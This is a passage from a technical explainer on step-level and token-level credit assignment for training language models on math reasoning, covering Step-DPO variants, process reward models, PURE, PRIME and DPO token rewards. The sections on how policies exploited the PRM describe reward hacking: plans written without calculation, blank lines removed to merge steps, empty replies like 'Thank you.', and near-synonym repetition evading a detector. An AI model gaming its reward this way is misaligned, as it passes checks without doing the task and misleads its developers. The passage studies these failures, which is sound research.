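This method can use solution B, since a flawed response doesn't need to be paired with a better one. The step term discourages B's two wrong steps, but the outcome term encourages the whole response. With equal weights, the terms cancel on those two steps at the start of training, so the developer has to give the step term more weight to discourage those steps. Lin and colleagues discard any problem for which all eight sampled answers are right, which removes many of the cases where only step labels could separate good responses from flawed ones.

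*GPO* (Guided Pivotal Optimization; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses rollouts to choose the step. It estimates the chance of a correct answer after each step, picks the step that raised this chance most, and samples two continuations from there, one that succeeds and one that fails. It also applies the idea to PPO, and reports gains across seven datasets and five training algorithms.

The pivotal step can be wrong. In B, it is the false "6 × 2 = 8", which raised the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.95. Both continuations would contain B's two wrong steps, which would then cancel. In D, every continuation after the wrong division fails, so there is no pair.

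Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, apply Step-DPO to longer responses. They split the policy in two. A small set of added parameters acts as a planner and writes a short description of the next step, then the base model writes the step itself. Both parts learn from pairs. For each pair, the policy writes two versions of a plan or step after the same text, and rollouts from a small model, or from the base model on the hardest benchmarks, estimate the chance $g$ of a right answer after each. The researchers keep the pair only if

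$$\log g(x,s_+)-\log g(x,s_-)>0.4,$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the better and worse versions. The better one must make success about 1.5 times as likely. They then train on the pairs, sample new ones from the updated policy, and repeat.

Because the rule compares logarithms, it is sensitive to noise when success is rare. Suppose two steps each lead to the right answer 5% of the time. With eight rollouts from each, there is a 45% chance that one step has at least one success and the other has none. Counting successes alone would then give a huge difference between two equally good steps. Xiong and colleagues use a sampling method with a learned estimate of success, which should reduce this noise, but the 0.4 threshold can't remove it.

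| Method | What it needs besides an answer key | What the step-level loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | a person or strong model to find the first error | one step |
| SCDPO | nothing | everything after the cut |
| Step-KTO | a judge model and worked solutions | each labelled step |
| GPO with DPO | rollouts from every step | everything after the pivotal step |
| Multi-level Step-DPO | rollouts from both versions of a step | one step or plan |

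Tree search is another common source of pairs. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), MCTS-DPO explores a tree of possible steps and pairs those with high estimated values with those with low ones. For AI agents, CausalFlow changes individual steps to find which one caused a failure, then pairs the faulty step with a validated correction.

### How much step-level pairs help

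The clearest early results compare step-level pairs with the same amount of ordinary DPO data. These are 2024 experiments on models that are now well behind, and the figures are percentages of MATH problems solved:

| Method | Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Step-level pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| SCDPO | Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
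| SCDPO | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| SCDPO | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| SCDPO | InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

The Step-DPO rows use 5,000 pairs. With the full 10,000, Step-DPO brought Qwen2-72B to 64.7%. The SCDPO rows for the Mistral models use about 30,000 pairs. Step-level pairs scored higher in every comparison, but by only 0.3 to 2.2 points. On a test of 5,000 problems, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about one point. The comparison here is more precise because the models answered the same problems, but a gap of 0.3 could still be due to chance.

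*Step-KTO* reports a larger gain, from 53.4% to 63.2% on 500 MATH problems. The paper describes 53.4% as a starting point in one place and as a baseline's score in another, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the step labels.

Xiong and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to current reasoning models, because the training responses ran to as many as 8,192 tokens. All four methods had the same training data budget, and the scores are averages over mathematics, science and logic benchmarks:

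| Base model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Multi-level Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO now beats ordinary DPO by about 6 to 7.5 points. One likely reason is that long responses contain more text unrelated to the error, though the training set-up also differs from the one used in 2024. But Step-DPO only matches GRPO, which uses outcome feedback. This suggests that step-level pairs fix a weakness of DPO on long responses more than they improve on outcome feedback. The multi-level version beats GRPO, but it also has a planner. The Llama version with the planner scored 55.3 when trained on ordinary DPO pairs, so the planner and the step-level pairs both contributed.

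### Pairs from easy problems

A model that builds its own pairs must solve a problem at least once to get a pair from it. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is only about 8%. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question in Lai and colleagues' training data, and at least half the responses were right for 75.6% of the questions.

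The need for a success probably isn't the only cause. Problems that the model always solves also produce no pairs, because there is no wrong response to correct. Lai and colleagues may have started from easy questions. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, which are newer than most of the models in the Step-DPO experiments and may solve more of the same questions.

ISLA takes its preferred steps from written solutions to about 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong in all eight attempts. At each point in a solution, the next written step is preferred and the model's own suggestion for that step is dispreferred. ISLA then keeps the written steps that most increase the model's chance of a right answer and are hard for the model to predict.

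ISLA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 55.0%, using 12% as many preferred tokens as ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO reached 52.5%, and step-level DPO on all the steps reached 53.7%. Training on a random selection of the same size reached 52.0%, so ISLA's choice of steps accounts for 3.0 of the 6.4 points gained.

However, ISLA doesn't check that the model's suggested step is wrong, so it also trains the model against valid steps that take a different route from the written solution. The preferred steps also come from outside the policy, and Lai and colleagues found such steps less effective than the model's own. But the model may have no correct steps of its own on problems it never solves.

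### When the preferred step also becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected completions, so training can lower the probability of the preferred completion as well as the rejected one. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. Pairs that differ by only a few tokens are prone to it, and step-level methods often produce such pairs.

A small example shows how it happens. After "20 − 8 =", suppose the policy writes 12 with probability 0.6, 13 with probability 0.3 and 14 with probability 0.1. A language model summarises the text so far in an internal vector, and it scores each possible next token $k$ by multiplying that vector with the token's own vector, $e_k$. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction $e_{12}-e_{13}$, so the score of each token changes in proportion to

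$$e_k\cdot(e_{12}-e_{13}).$$

If $e_{12}=(2,1)$, $e_{13}=(3,0)$ and $e_{14}=(0,2)$, the direction $e_{12}-e_{13}$ is (−1, 1), and moving one unit along it changes the three scores by −1, −3 and +2. The gap between 12 and 13 grows by 2, so the loss falls. But the probability of 12 drops from 0.6 to 0.23, while that of 14 rises from 0.1 to 0.76, even though 14 isn't in the pair. This happens because the vectors for 12 and 13 overlap so much that lowering the score of 13 also lowers the score of 12. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the other parameters as well, so the effect may be much weaker or absent for a given pair.

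It is also easier to reduce the loss by lowering the probability of the bad step than by raising that of the good one. Raising the probability of 12 from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.51 to the gap in log-probability, while cutting that of 13 from 0.3 to 0.001 adds 5.7. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work that found DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

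The usual training charts may not show the problem. Lai and colleagues tracked how often the model ranked the preferred step higher, and by how much. Both measures depend only on the gap, so in the example above they would improve even as the right answer became less likely.

One remedy is to add a term that directly rewards the preferred text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

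where $\alpha$ sets its strength. IRPO, one of the baselines in *Step-KTO*, includes a term of this kind to stabilise training. On its own, such a term can also make similar wrong text more likely, which is a problem Lai and colleagues describe in ordinary fine-tuning, so the DPO part is still necessary. A variant called DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

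Developers can also give near-identical pairs less influence. *TPO* (2024) adjusts each step's reward according to how closely the step correlates with its paired step, so that training focuses on steps that clearly differ. Step-KTO judges each step separately, so lowering a correct step's probability relative to the policy's average drift always increases that step's loss.

Sampling new pairs during training helps in another way. A fixed dataset doesn't penalise the 14 because no pair contains it. If the updated policy generates the next round of pairs, as in Xiong and colleagues' method, 14 will appear often and can become the dispreferred step.

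## Step-level rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and a PRM can score every step. The training algorithm then converts those scores into advantages, and the formula it uses matters about as much as the accuracy of the scores.

### Adding up the scores

Shao and colleagues gave the simplest formula in the same paper that introduced GRPO. The PRM scores every step of every response in the group. The algorithm normalises these scores together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response:

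$$\tilde r_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf R)}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf R)},\qquad A_{i,t}=\sum_{j\ge s(t)}\tilde r_{i,j}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$, $\mathbf R$ is the set of all step scores in the group, and $s(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$. The sum leaves out earlier steps because a token can't affect text that comes before it.

Eight of the twelve steps in the four solutions to Ann's problem are valid. If a PRM correctly scores each valid step 1 and each invalid step 0, the mean score is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. After normalisation, a valid step has a reward of +0.71 and an invalid one −1.41.

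| Solution | Step labels | Advantage, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Advantage with outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | +2.12 | +1.41 | +0.71 | +1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | −2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1 |
| D | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | +1.41 | +0.71 | −1 |

This is a clear improvement for solution B. With outcome feedback, training made only B's 6 more likely after "12 ÷ 3 =". With step-level rewards, it makes the 4 more likely and the 6 less likely. But D's wrong division gets no penalty, because the rewards for the two valid steps after it cancel its −1.41.

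Shao and colleagues found that process feedback beat outcome feedback when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The process feedback came from a process reward model (PRM) trained on rollout labels. Their main training run capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Later researchers ran into a problem that has little chance to arise in such short responses.

### Why a sum rewards extra steps

Suppose that after the wrong division, D adds five true but useless lines, such as "20 is more than 6", and the PRM marks them all as valid. The group now has 17 step scores, 13 of them for valid steps, so each valid step contributes +0.55 and each wrong one −1.80. The advantage of D's wrong division becomes −1.80 + 7 × 0.55 = +2.08, while that of A's correct division is 3 × 0.55 = +1.66, so training would reinforce the wrong division more strongly than the correct one.

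A better baseline would make the updates less noisy, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to add steps. The policy still maximises the total score, and each extra step with a positive score raises that total whether or not it helps Ann. If most scores are negative, the policy has an incentive to stop early instead.

Summing step rewards is harmless if each reward measures the step's progress towards a right answer, because the intermediate values cancel and a useless line earns zero. Validity scores don't cancel, so every true line earns something. Solvability scores don't cancel either, so a response that is going well earns the same credit again with every line it adds.

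### Letting the worst step decide

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed a mismatch between two uses of PRMs. When developers use a PRM to choose between finished responses, they often score each response by its lowest-scoring step. When they train on the same PRM, they add the scores up. The paper's method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), uses the minimum in training too. If $w$ is the position of the worst step, the return from step $t$ is

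$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score. Later steps get nothing, since they can't change the minimum.

Solutions C and D each have one wrong step, so they show the difference most simply. Give each valid step +1 and each wrong one −1, and leave out the baseline:

| Solution | Step scores | Returns with the sum | Returns with the minimum |
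|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| D | −1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 0 |

Taking the minimum penalises D's wrong division however many valid steps follow it. It also gives C's two correct steps the same penalty as C's wrong subtraction, as outcome feedback does. PURE therefore discards some of the PRM's information about where the error is, but its reward is harder to inflate.

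Cheng and colleagues implement this without changing the rest of the training code. They multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i.$$

The algorithm then sums the transformed scores as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and the others drop to zero, so the sum equals the minimum. With $T=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0999, which add up to almost exactly 0.1. With $T=1$ they would add up to 0.46, well above the minimum. In a test of three temperatures, 0.1 gave an average score of 45.6, while 0.01 and 1 both gave 42.8.

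The paper includes a training response that illustrates the problem with summing. The task was to rotate one complex number around another, and the response spent three steps planning and six carrying out the plan, with several errors. Summing gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and all six solution steps negative advantages, so training would encourage the policy to plan and discourage it from calculating. With the transformed scores, all nine advantages were negative, and the first incorrect step received the largest penalty, −0.32.

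### What PURE achieved

A process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the best PRM in the original benchmark paper. Shao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

They then trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with different rewards. One version used only a check of the final answer and another used only the PRM, with no answer key. A third used the PRM on every problem and the answer check on a tenth of them. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

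| Base model | Before | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

PRM rewards alone did about as well as answer checks. On MATH-500, the versions with a PRM reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps, which fits the idea that a dense signal speeds up learning.

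The headline result of 53.3 is 5.0 points above training on answer checks alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so that rise is a difference of nine questions. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 0.6 points. The gains for the other two base models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, depend much less on AMC23 and are better evidence that the combination helps.

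When the scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had answer checks. By step 80 the average score was around 30, well below the untrained model's. Using the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but when the PRM was the only reward, training still broke down at step 270. The PRM's reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply.

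The researchers report the best saved version of each model, so the PRM-only scores in the table probably come from before this point. A developer with no answer key would struggle to know when to stop training.

### How policies exploited the PRM

This kind of failure is called *reward hacking*: training increases the reward without teaching the model to do the task. Cheng and colleagues saw three forms of it.

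When step scores were summed, the policy wrote plans without carrying them out. Asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10^\circ+1/\sin^2 20^\circ+1/\sin^2 40^\circ$, it wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add up the results, but never calculated a number. Each step was sensible advice, so a judge scoring steps individually had little reason to mark any of them down.

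Another failure came from one version of the baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other responses and so penalised a response more heavily the more steps it had. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy learned to write without blank lines, which turned the whole solution into a single step. In the paper's example, the policy has to find the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. Its single block of text starts with a correct description of the triangle, then places the corners at coordinates that contradict the given sides, and arrives at $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. PURE avoids this failure by dividing the baseline by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

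When the PRM was the only reward, the third form was the most common, and training always reached it eventually. The policy stopped answering and wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no error as the opening of a solution, and the score doesn't reflect that the response ends there. Taking the minimum of the step scores may make this worse, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Checking even a few final answers fixes the problem, because these responses never give the correct one.

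Answer checks can also reinforce bad responses that reach the right answer. In a run that used both rewards and doubled the PRM's scores, training went well until step 361, when some long, repetitive responses began to reach the right answer. The answer check rewarded them, and within five updates training had collapsed into endless repetition. Counting repetitive responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector failed to detect. The PRM also failed to detect the repetition, since its training data contained nothing like it.

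### Conservative answers in multimodal models

Replacing the sum with an average removes the reward for padding, but training on the scores can still lower accuracy. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems with pictures. One version of the reward added the average step score to the outcome reward, and another gave each step its own score on top of the outcome reward. With both, the responses became shorter, with fewer steps, and test accuracy ended lower than with plain GRPO using outcome feedback.

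The paper traces this to the PRM's training labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps after the first error almost never lead to a right answer, so they get negative labels. The PRM therefore learns to score later steps lower. A policy trained on its scores does best by stopping early and relying on simple pattern-matching instead of working the problem through. Averaging the step scores also encourages stopping early. If a response has steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, where the last is an optional check, leaving out the check raises the average from 0.8 to 0.9.

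However, the PRM was still good at picking the best of several responses, and at spotting errors, throughout training. The researchers concluded that its relative judgments were more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Their method, PS-GRPO, looks for the largest relative fall in the score from one step to the next,

$$\delta=\max_j\frac{r_j-r_{j+1}}{r_j},$$

and treats a fall above a threshold $\rho$ as a sign of an error. The reward for the whole response is 1 if the answer is right and there is no such fall, $1-\gamma$ if the answer is right but there is one, and 0 if the answer is wrong.

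Solution B would get $1-\gamma$ if the PRM detected its false division, so this resembles the penalty for flawed positives in *FAPO*. It also limits the damage the PRM can do. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever score the PRM gives it, and no response can get more than a right answer already does, so a policy gains nothing by padding or by writing "Thank you." It can still avoid steps that make the score fall, including a mistake that it would have gone on to correct. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 54.7 to 58.2 on average across six benchmarks. The final reward is again one number per response, so the step scores affect what the policy learns, but the reward doesn't indicate which step to change.

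### Process rewards learned from answers

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy starts producing text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. Shao and colleagues retrained their reward model on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% of the older data, and saw a large improvement, mainly in the first round. Retraining with human step labels would be very expensive. Implicit process rewards avoid this expense by using only checks of the final answer.

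The idea, from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), reuses the trick behind DPO. Take a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and define the reward of a whole response as how much more likely it is under $\pi_\phi$ than under a reference model:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

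The model $\pi_\phi$ is trained so that $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ predicts whether the answer is right. Training needs only one label per response, but the reward $r_\phi(y)$ is a sum with one term per token, so adding the terms within a step gives that step's reward.

These terms do have a meaning. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, the running total up to token $t$ is

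$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big].$$

$q_t$ is a kind of average of the predicted reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the response, with extra weight on the best ones. A step's reward is the change in $q_t$, so implicit rewards measure something close to progress. A useless line earns roughly zero reward, which removes the main danger of summing step rewards. But the equation holds for any $\pi_\phi$, even an untrained one, so the step rewards are only as good as the model's predictions of the final answer.

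They can also miss errors that checking those answers would miss. A model that had learned the success rates in the pens example would give B's false "6 × 2 = 8" a large positive reward. It might do better in practice, since Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained reward model was better at spotting bad steps than at predicting answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement, though those labels also come from checking final answers.

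PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), developed by Cui and colleagues in 2025, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the policy generates a group of responses, a program checks the answers, and the results are used to update $\pi_\phi$ on the same batch. The advantage then combines the outcome reward with implicit rewards from the updated $\pi_\phi$. The process part of the advantage varies from step to step. For the outcome part, PRIME takes each response's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other responses. With the four pens solutions, A and B would get 1 − 1/3 = +0.67, and C and D would get 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

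Each batch of answer checks updates the reward model, so it keeps up with the policy with little extra labelling. The benefit of the dense rewards is less clear. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9, compared with 48.3 for a model trained on answer checks alone. The two models had different training data, so such a small gap doesn't show whether the dense rewards help.

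*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to AI agents, where a step is one action in an environment. The paper points out that PRIME works only when the outcome is simply right or wrong. Its method trains $\pi_\phi$ with the DPO loss on pairs of attempts at the same task, using the policy from before the current update as the reference model. This requires only a ranking of the two attempts, so the method also works with graded outcomes.

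### When every answer is wrong

Implicit rewards still get all their information from answer checks, which provide very little information about problems that the policy never solves. A judge that evaluates the steps can still distinguish between responses to those problems.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a general language model as this judge. It gets a reference solution, reads the response sentence by sentence and looks for the first clear error, and a majority vote over several readings decides where the error is. If the first error in a five-step response is in the fourth step, the response scores 3/5. With $\text{RTS}(y)$ as this fraction, the reward for a wrong answer is

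$$r(y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta(\text{RTS}(y)-\gamma)\big)},$$

and a right answer still gets 1. Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the reward rises and $\gamma$ sets where the rise is centred.

Suppose the policy produces only C and D. C goes wrong at its third step and scores 2/3, while D goes wrong at its first step and scores 0. After GRPO's normalisation, C gets an advantage of +1 and D gets −1, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, whereas outcome feedback alone would produce no update.

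The judge locates C's error in the final subtraction, but every token of C gets the same +1, so training makes "20 − 8 = 13" more likely along with the two correct steps. Using the fraction of steps before the error as the score could also reward padding. If D began with four true statements about pens, it would score 4/7. Chen and colleagues don't report any such padding, and they argue that judging correctness directly is less open to reward hacking than predicting success.

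In experiments on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the method improved the average over nine benchmarks, though it didn't help on every one. The gains came mostly in the early and middle parts of training, when groups with only wrong answers are common. The method also worked with open judge models such as QwQ-32B. The judge doesn't need to know how to solve the problem itself, since it has the reference solution.

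Chen and colleagues think it appropriate that GRPO makes no update when every answer is *right*. This overlooks groups where some right answers are flawed positives like B. The same judge could also tell these apart from the sound answers, but it would have to evaluate many more responses.

### What developers chose

The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists process reward models (PRMs) as an unsuccessful attempt, as Cheng and colleagues note, and gives three main reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, training against a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, while retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process. The paper still describes PRMs as useful for ranking finished responses, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to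 justify the extra computation.

PURE and PRIME partly address the third reason but do little about the other two, and steps become harder to define as responses get longer. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the use of PRMs in commercial reinforcement learning as limited compared with GRPO-style methods, and attributes this to reward hacking and the cost of step labels. According to the paper, PRM-based methods need more than 20 times as many rollouts as methods that use feedback on final answers. That figure applies to methods that label steps by sampling, so it doesn't apply to PRIME, which needs no extra rollouts for its labels.

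Some developers avoid scoring the steps for a different reason. They want the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to remain useful as evidence of what a model is doing, so they keep automated graders from seeing it. OpenAI (September 2026) discusses this choice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Keeping the reasoning from graders takes some care. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

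## Token-level credit derived from response-level labels

Process reward models add new judgments to training, which take extra work to produce and can be wrong. Some methods instead start from a label for the whole response, such as "better than the other one" or "right answer", and use either the model's own probabilities or extra rollouts to weight some tokens more heavily than others in the update.

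### DPO's reward for a single token

DPO's implied reward for a response splits into one term per token, just as it splits into one term per step:

$$\hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The parts of a sum don't necessarily mean anything on their own. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) worked out what the parts would mean if training went perfectly.

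They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added. Each action can earn a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses by their total rewards. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, after paying the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. That policy satisfies

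$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the *optimal advantage*, which is the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes to the optimal value $V^*$. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels too, and the result is exactly the DPO loss. In theory, a model that learns only from comparisons of whole responses therefore also learns an advantage for every token.

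As an example of these rewards, suppose that in the pens problem the reference model has the same success rates as before, the reward is 1 for £12 and 0 for any other answer, and $\beta=1$. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$ from some point, the value at that point is $\log(1-p+pe)$. Before the division, $p$ is 0.64 and the value is 0.74.

| Token after "12 ÷ 3 =" | Reference probability | Success rate afterwards | Value afterwards | Token reward | New probability |
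|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.19 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.66 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.74 | 0.05 |

The rewards rank the three tokens sensibly, although nobody has judged the division. But they measure progress rather than validity, so B's false "6 × 2 = 8" receives a reward of +0.89.

### Why preferences don't settle the token rewards

Many different token rewards fit the same preferences. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero for finished responses, and define

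$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Over a whole response, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt. The new rewards therefore predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

Suppose a reward function gives −1 to D's wrong 3 and 0 to all its other tokens. Let $\Phi$ be 1 for every unfinished text that starts with this wrong division, and 0 otherwise. If we add the change in $\Phi$ at each token to that token's reward, the wrong 3 gets −1 + 1 = 0 and D's last token gets 0 − 1 = −1. The penalty has moved from the wrong division to a valid subtraction, and no number of comparisons between finished responses could show which of the two reward functions is right.

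DPO's formula gives one version of the token-level reward, the optimal advantage, but only for a policy that has learned the preferences perfectly. In practice, each preference pair applies the same coefficient to the log-probability gradient of every token in the preferred response. Tokens still get different rewards because some appear in both good and bad responses, and because some have probabilities that can't rise much. A token with a reference probability of 0.99 can never have a log-ratio above about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 can reach about 3. Large positive rewards can therefore occur only on tokens to which the reference model gave a low probability.

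A reward of zero doesn't cleanly separate good tokens from bad ones either. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average reward of tokens drawn from the reference model is $-\beta$ times the divergence between that model and the policy, so it is negative whenever the two differ. In the table above it is −0.07, even though the policy has improved.

Their evidence that real DPO models assign credit well is qualitative. They trained the small language model Pythia 2.8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the summary to say 250,000 and a management job, then coloured each token by its reward. The colouring highlighted both errors and changed little elsewhere. They give a few more examples in an appendix and call for a larger study. Salaries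 and job titles are also among the hardest words in a summary to predict, so their rewards may vary more even without good credit assignment.

### Token weights inside the DPO loss

Several researchers have tried to improve DPO by giving some tokens more weight. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary DPO model and use it to compute $\hat r_t$ for every token in the data. They then train again from the start with a loss that weights each token's term by $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in the preferred response and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in the dispreferred one, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

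Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get their token scores by prompting. The reference model sees the response along with an instruction to rewrite it, either to make it better or to make it worse. A token scores well if the first instruction makes it more probable than the second does:

$$\hat r_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\right)-0.5.$$

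An extra term in the loss then raises the probability of high-scoring tokens and lowers that of low-scoring ones.

T-REG and TGDPO lead to almost the same update. Adding T-REG's term to the DPO gradient gives each token of the preferred response a coefficient of $\beta w(1+\alpha\hat r_t)$, and each token of the dispreferred one $-\beta w(1-\alpha\hat r_t)$, where $w$ is the weight that DPO gives the whole pair. These match TGDPO's weights, except that the scores come from a different source and $w$ does not depend on them. T-REG's scores also reflect what the reference model treats as a better answer, so they add some information beyond the preference label.

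Neither method pushes down a bad token in a preferred response. T-REG's scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues tried $\alpha$ only up to 0.5, so the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25. If B is the preferred response, its wrong 6 still gets at least three-quarters of the usual upward push. Zhu and colleagues' method requires positive weights, and a positive weight below 1 only slows the rise in a bad token's probability, although they write that such a weight would gradually make the token less probable.

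Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, update the weights throughout training. They assume that each $\hat r_t$ is a true token reward $r^*_t$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the weights are $c_t$, the noise in the response's total has variance $\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2$. Minimising this while keeping the signal $\sum_t c_t|r^*_t|$ fixed gives

$$c_t\propto\frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

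The true rewards and the noise are unknown, so a small network estimates the weight from $|\hat r_t|$ and the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which measures how widely that model spreads probability over tokens. The weights in each response average 1. But preferences don't determine a true reward for each token, as the example with D shows, and Zhao and colleagues adopt DPO's split of the reward among tokens as a convention. The formula also uses the size of the reward but not its sign, so a token with a large mistaken reward gets as much weight as one with a large correct reward.

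The paper's case for live weights is that token rankings change a lot during training. In a separate run on fixed samples, only 33.6% of the tokens whose weights were in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. DPO's raw rewards were more stable, with an overlap of 56% according to the paper's conclusion. Early weights are therefore a poor guide to late ones. This doesn't show that the late weights are more accurate, since weights also stabilise when the learning rate falls, as it does in the paper's training schedule.

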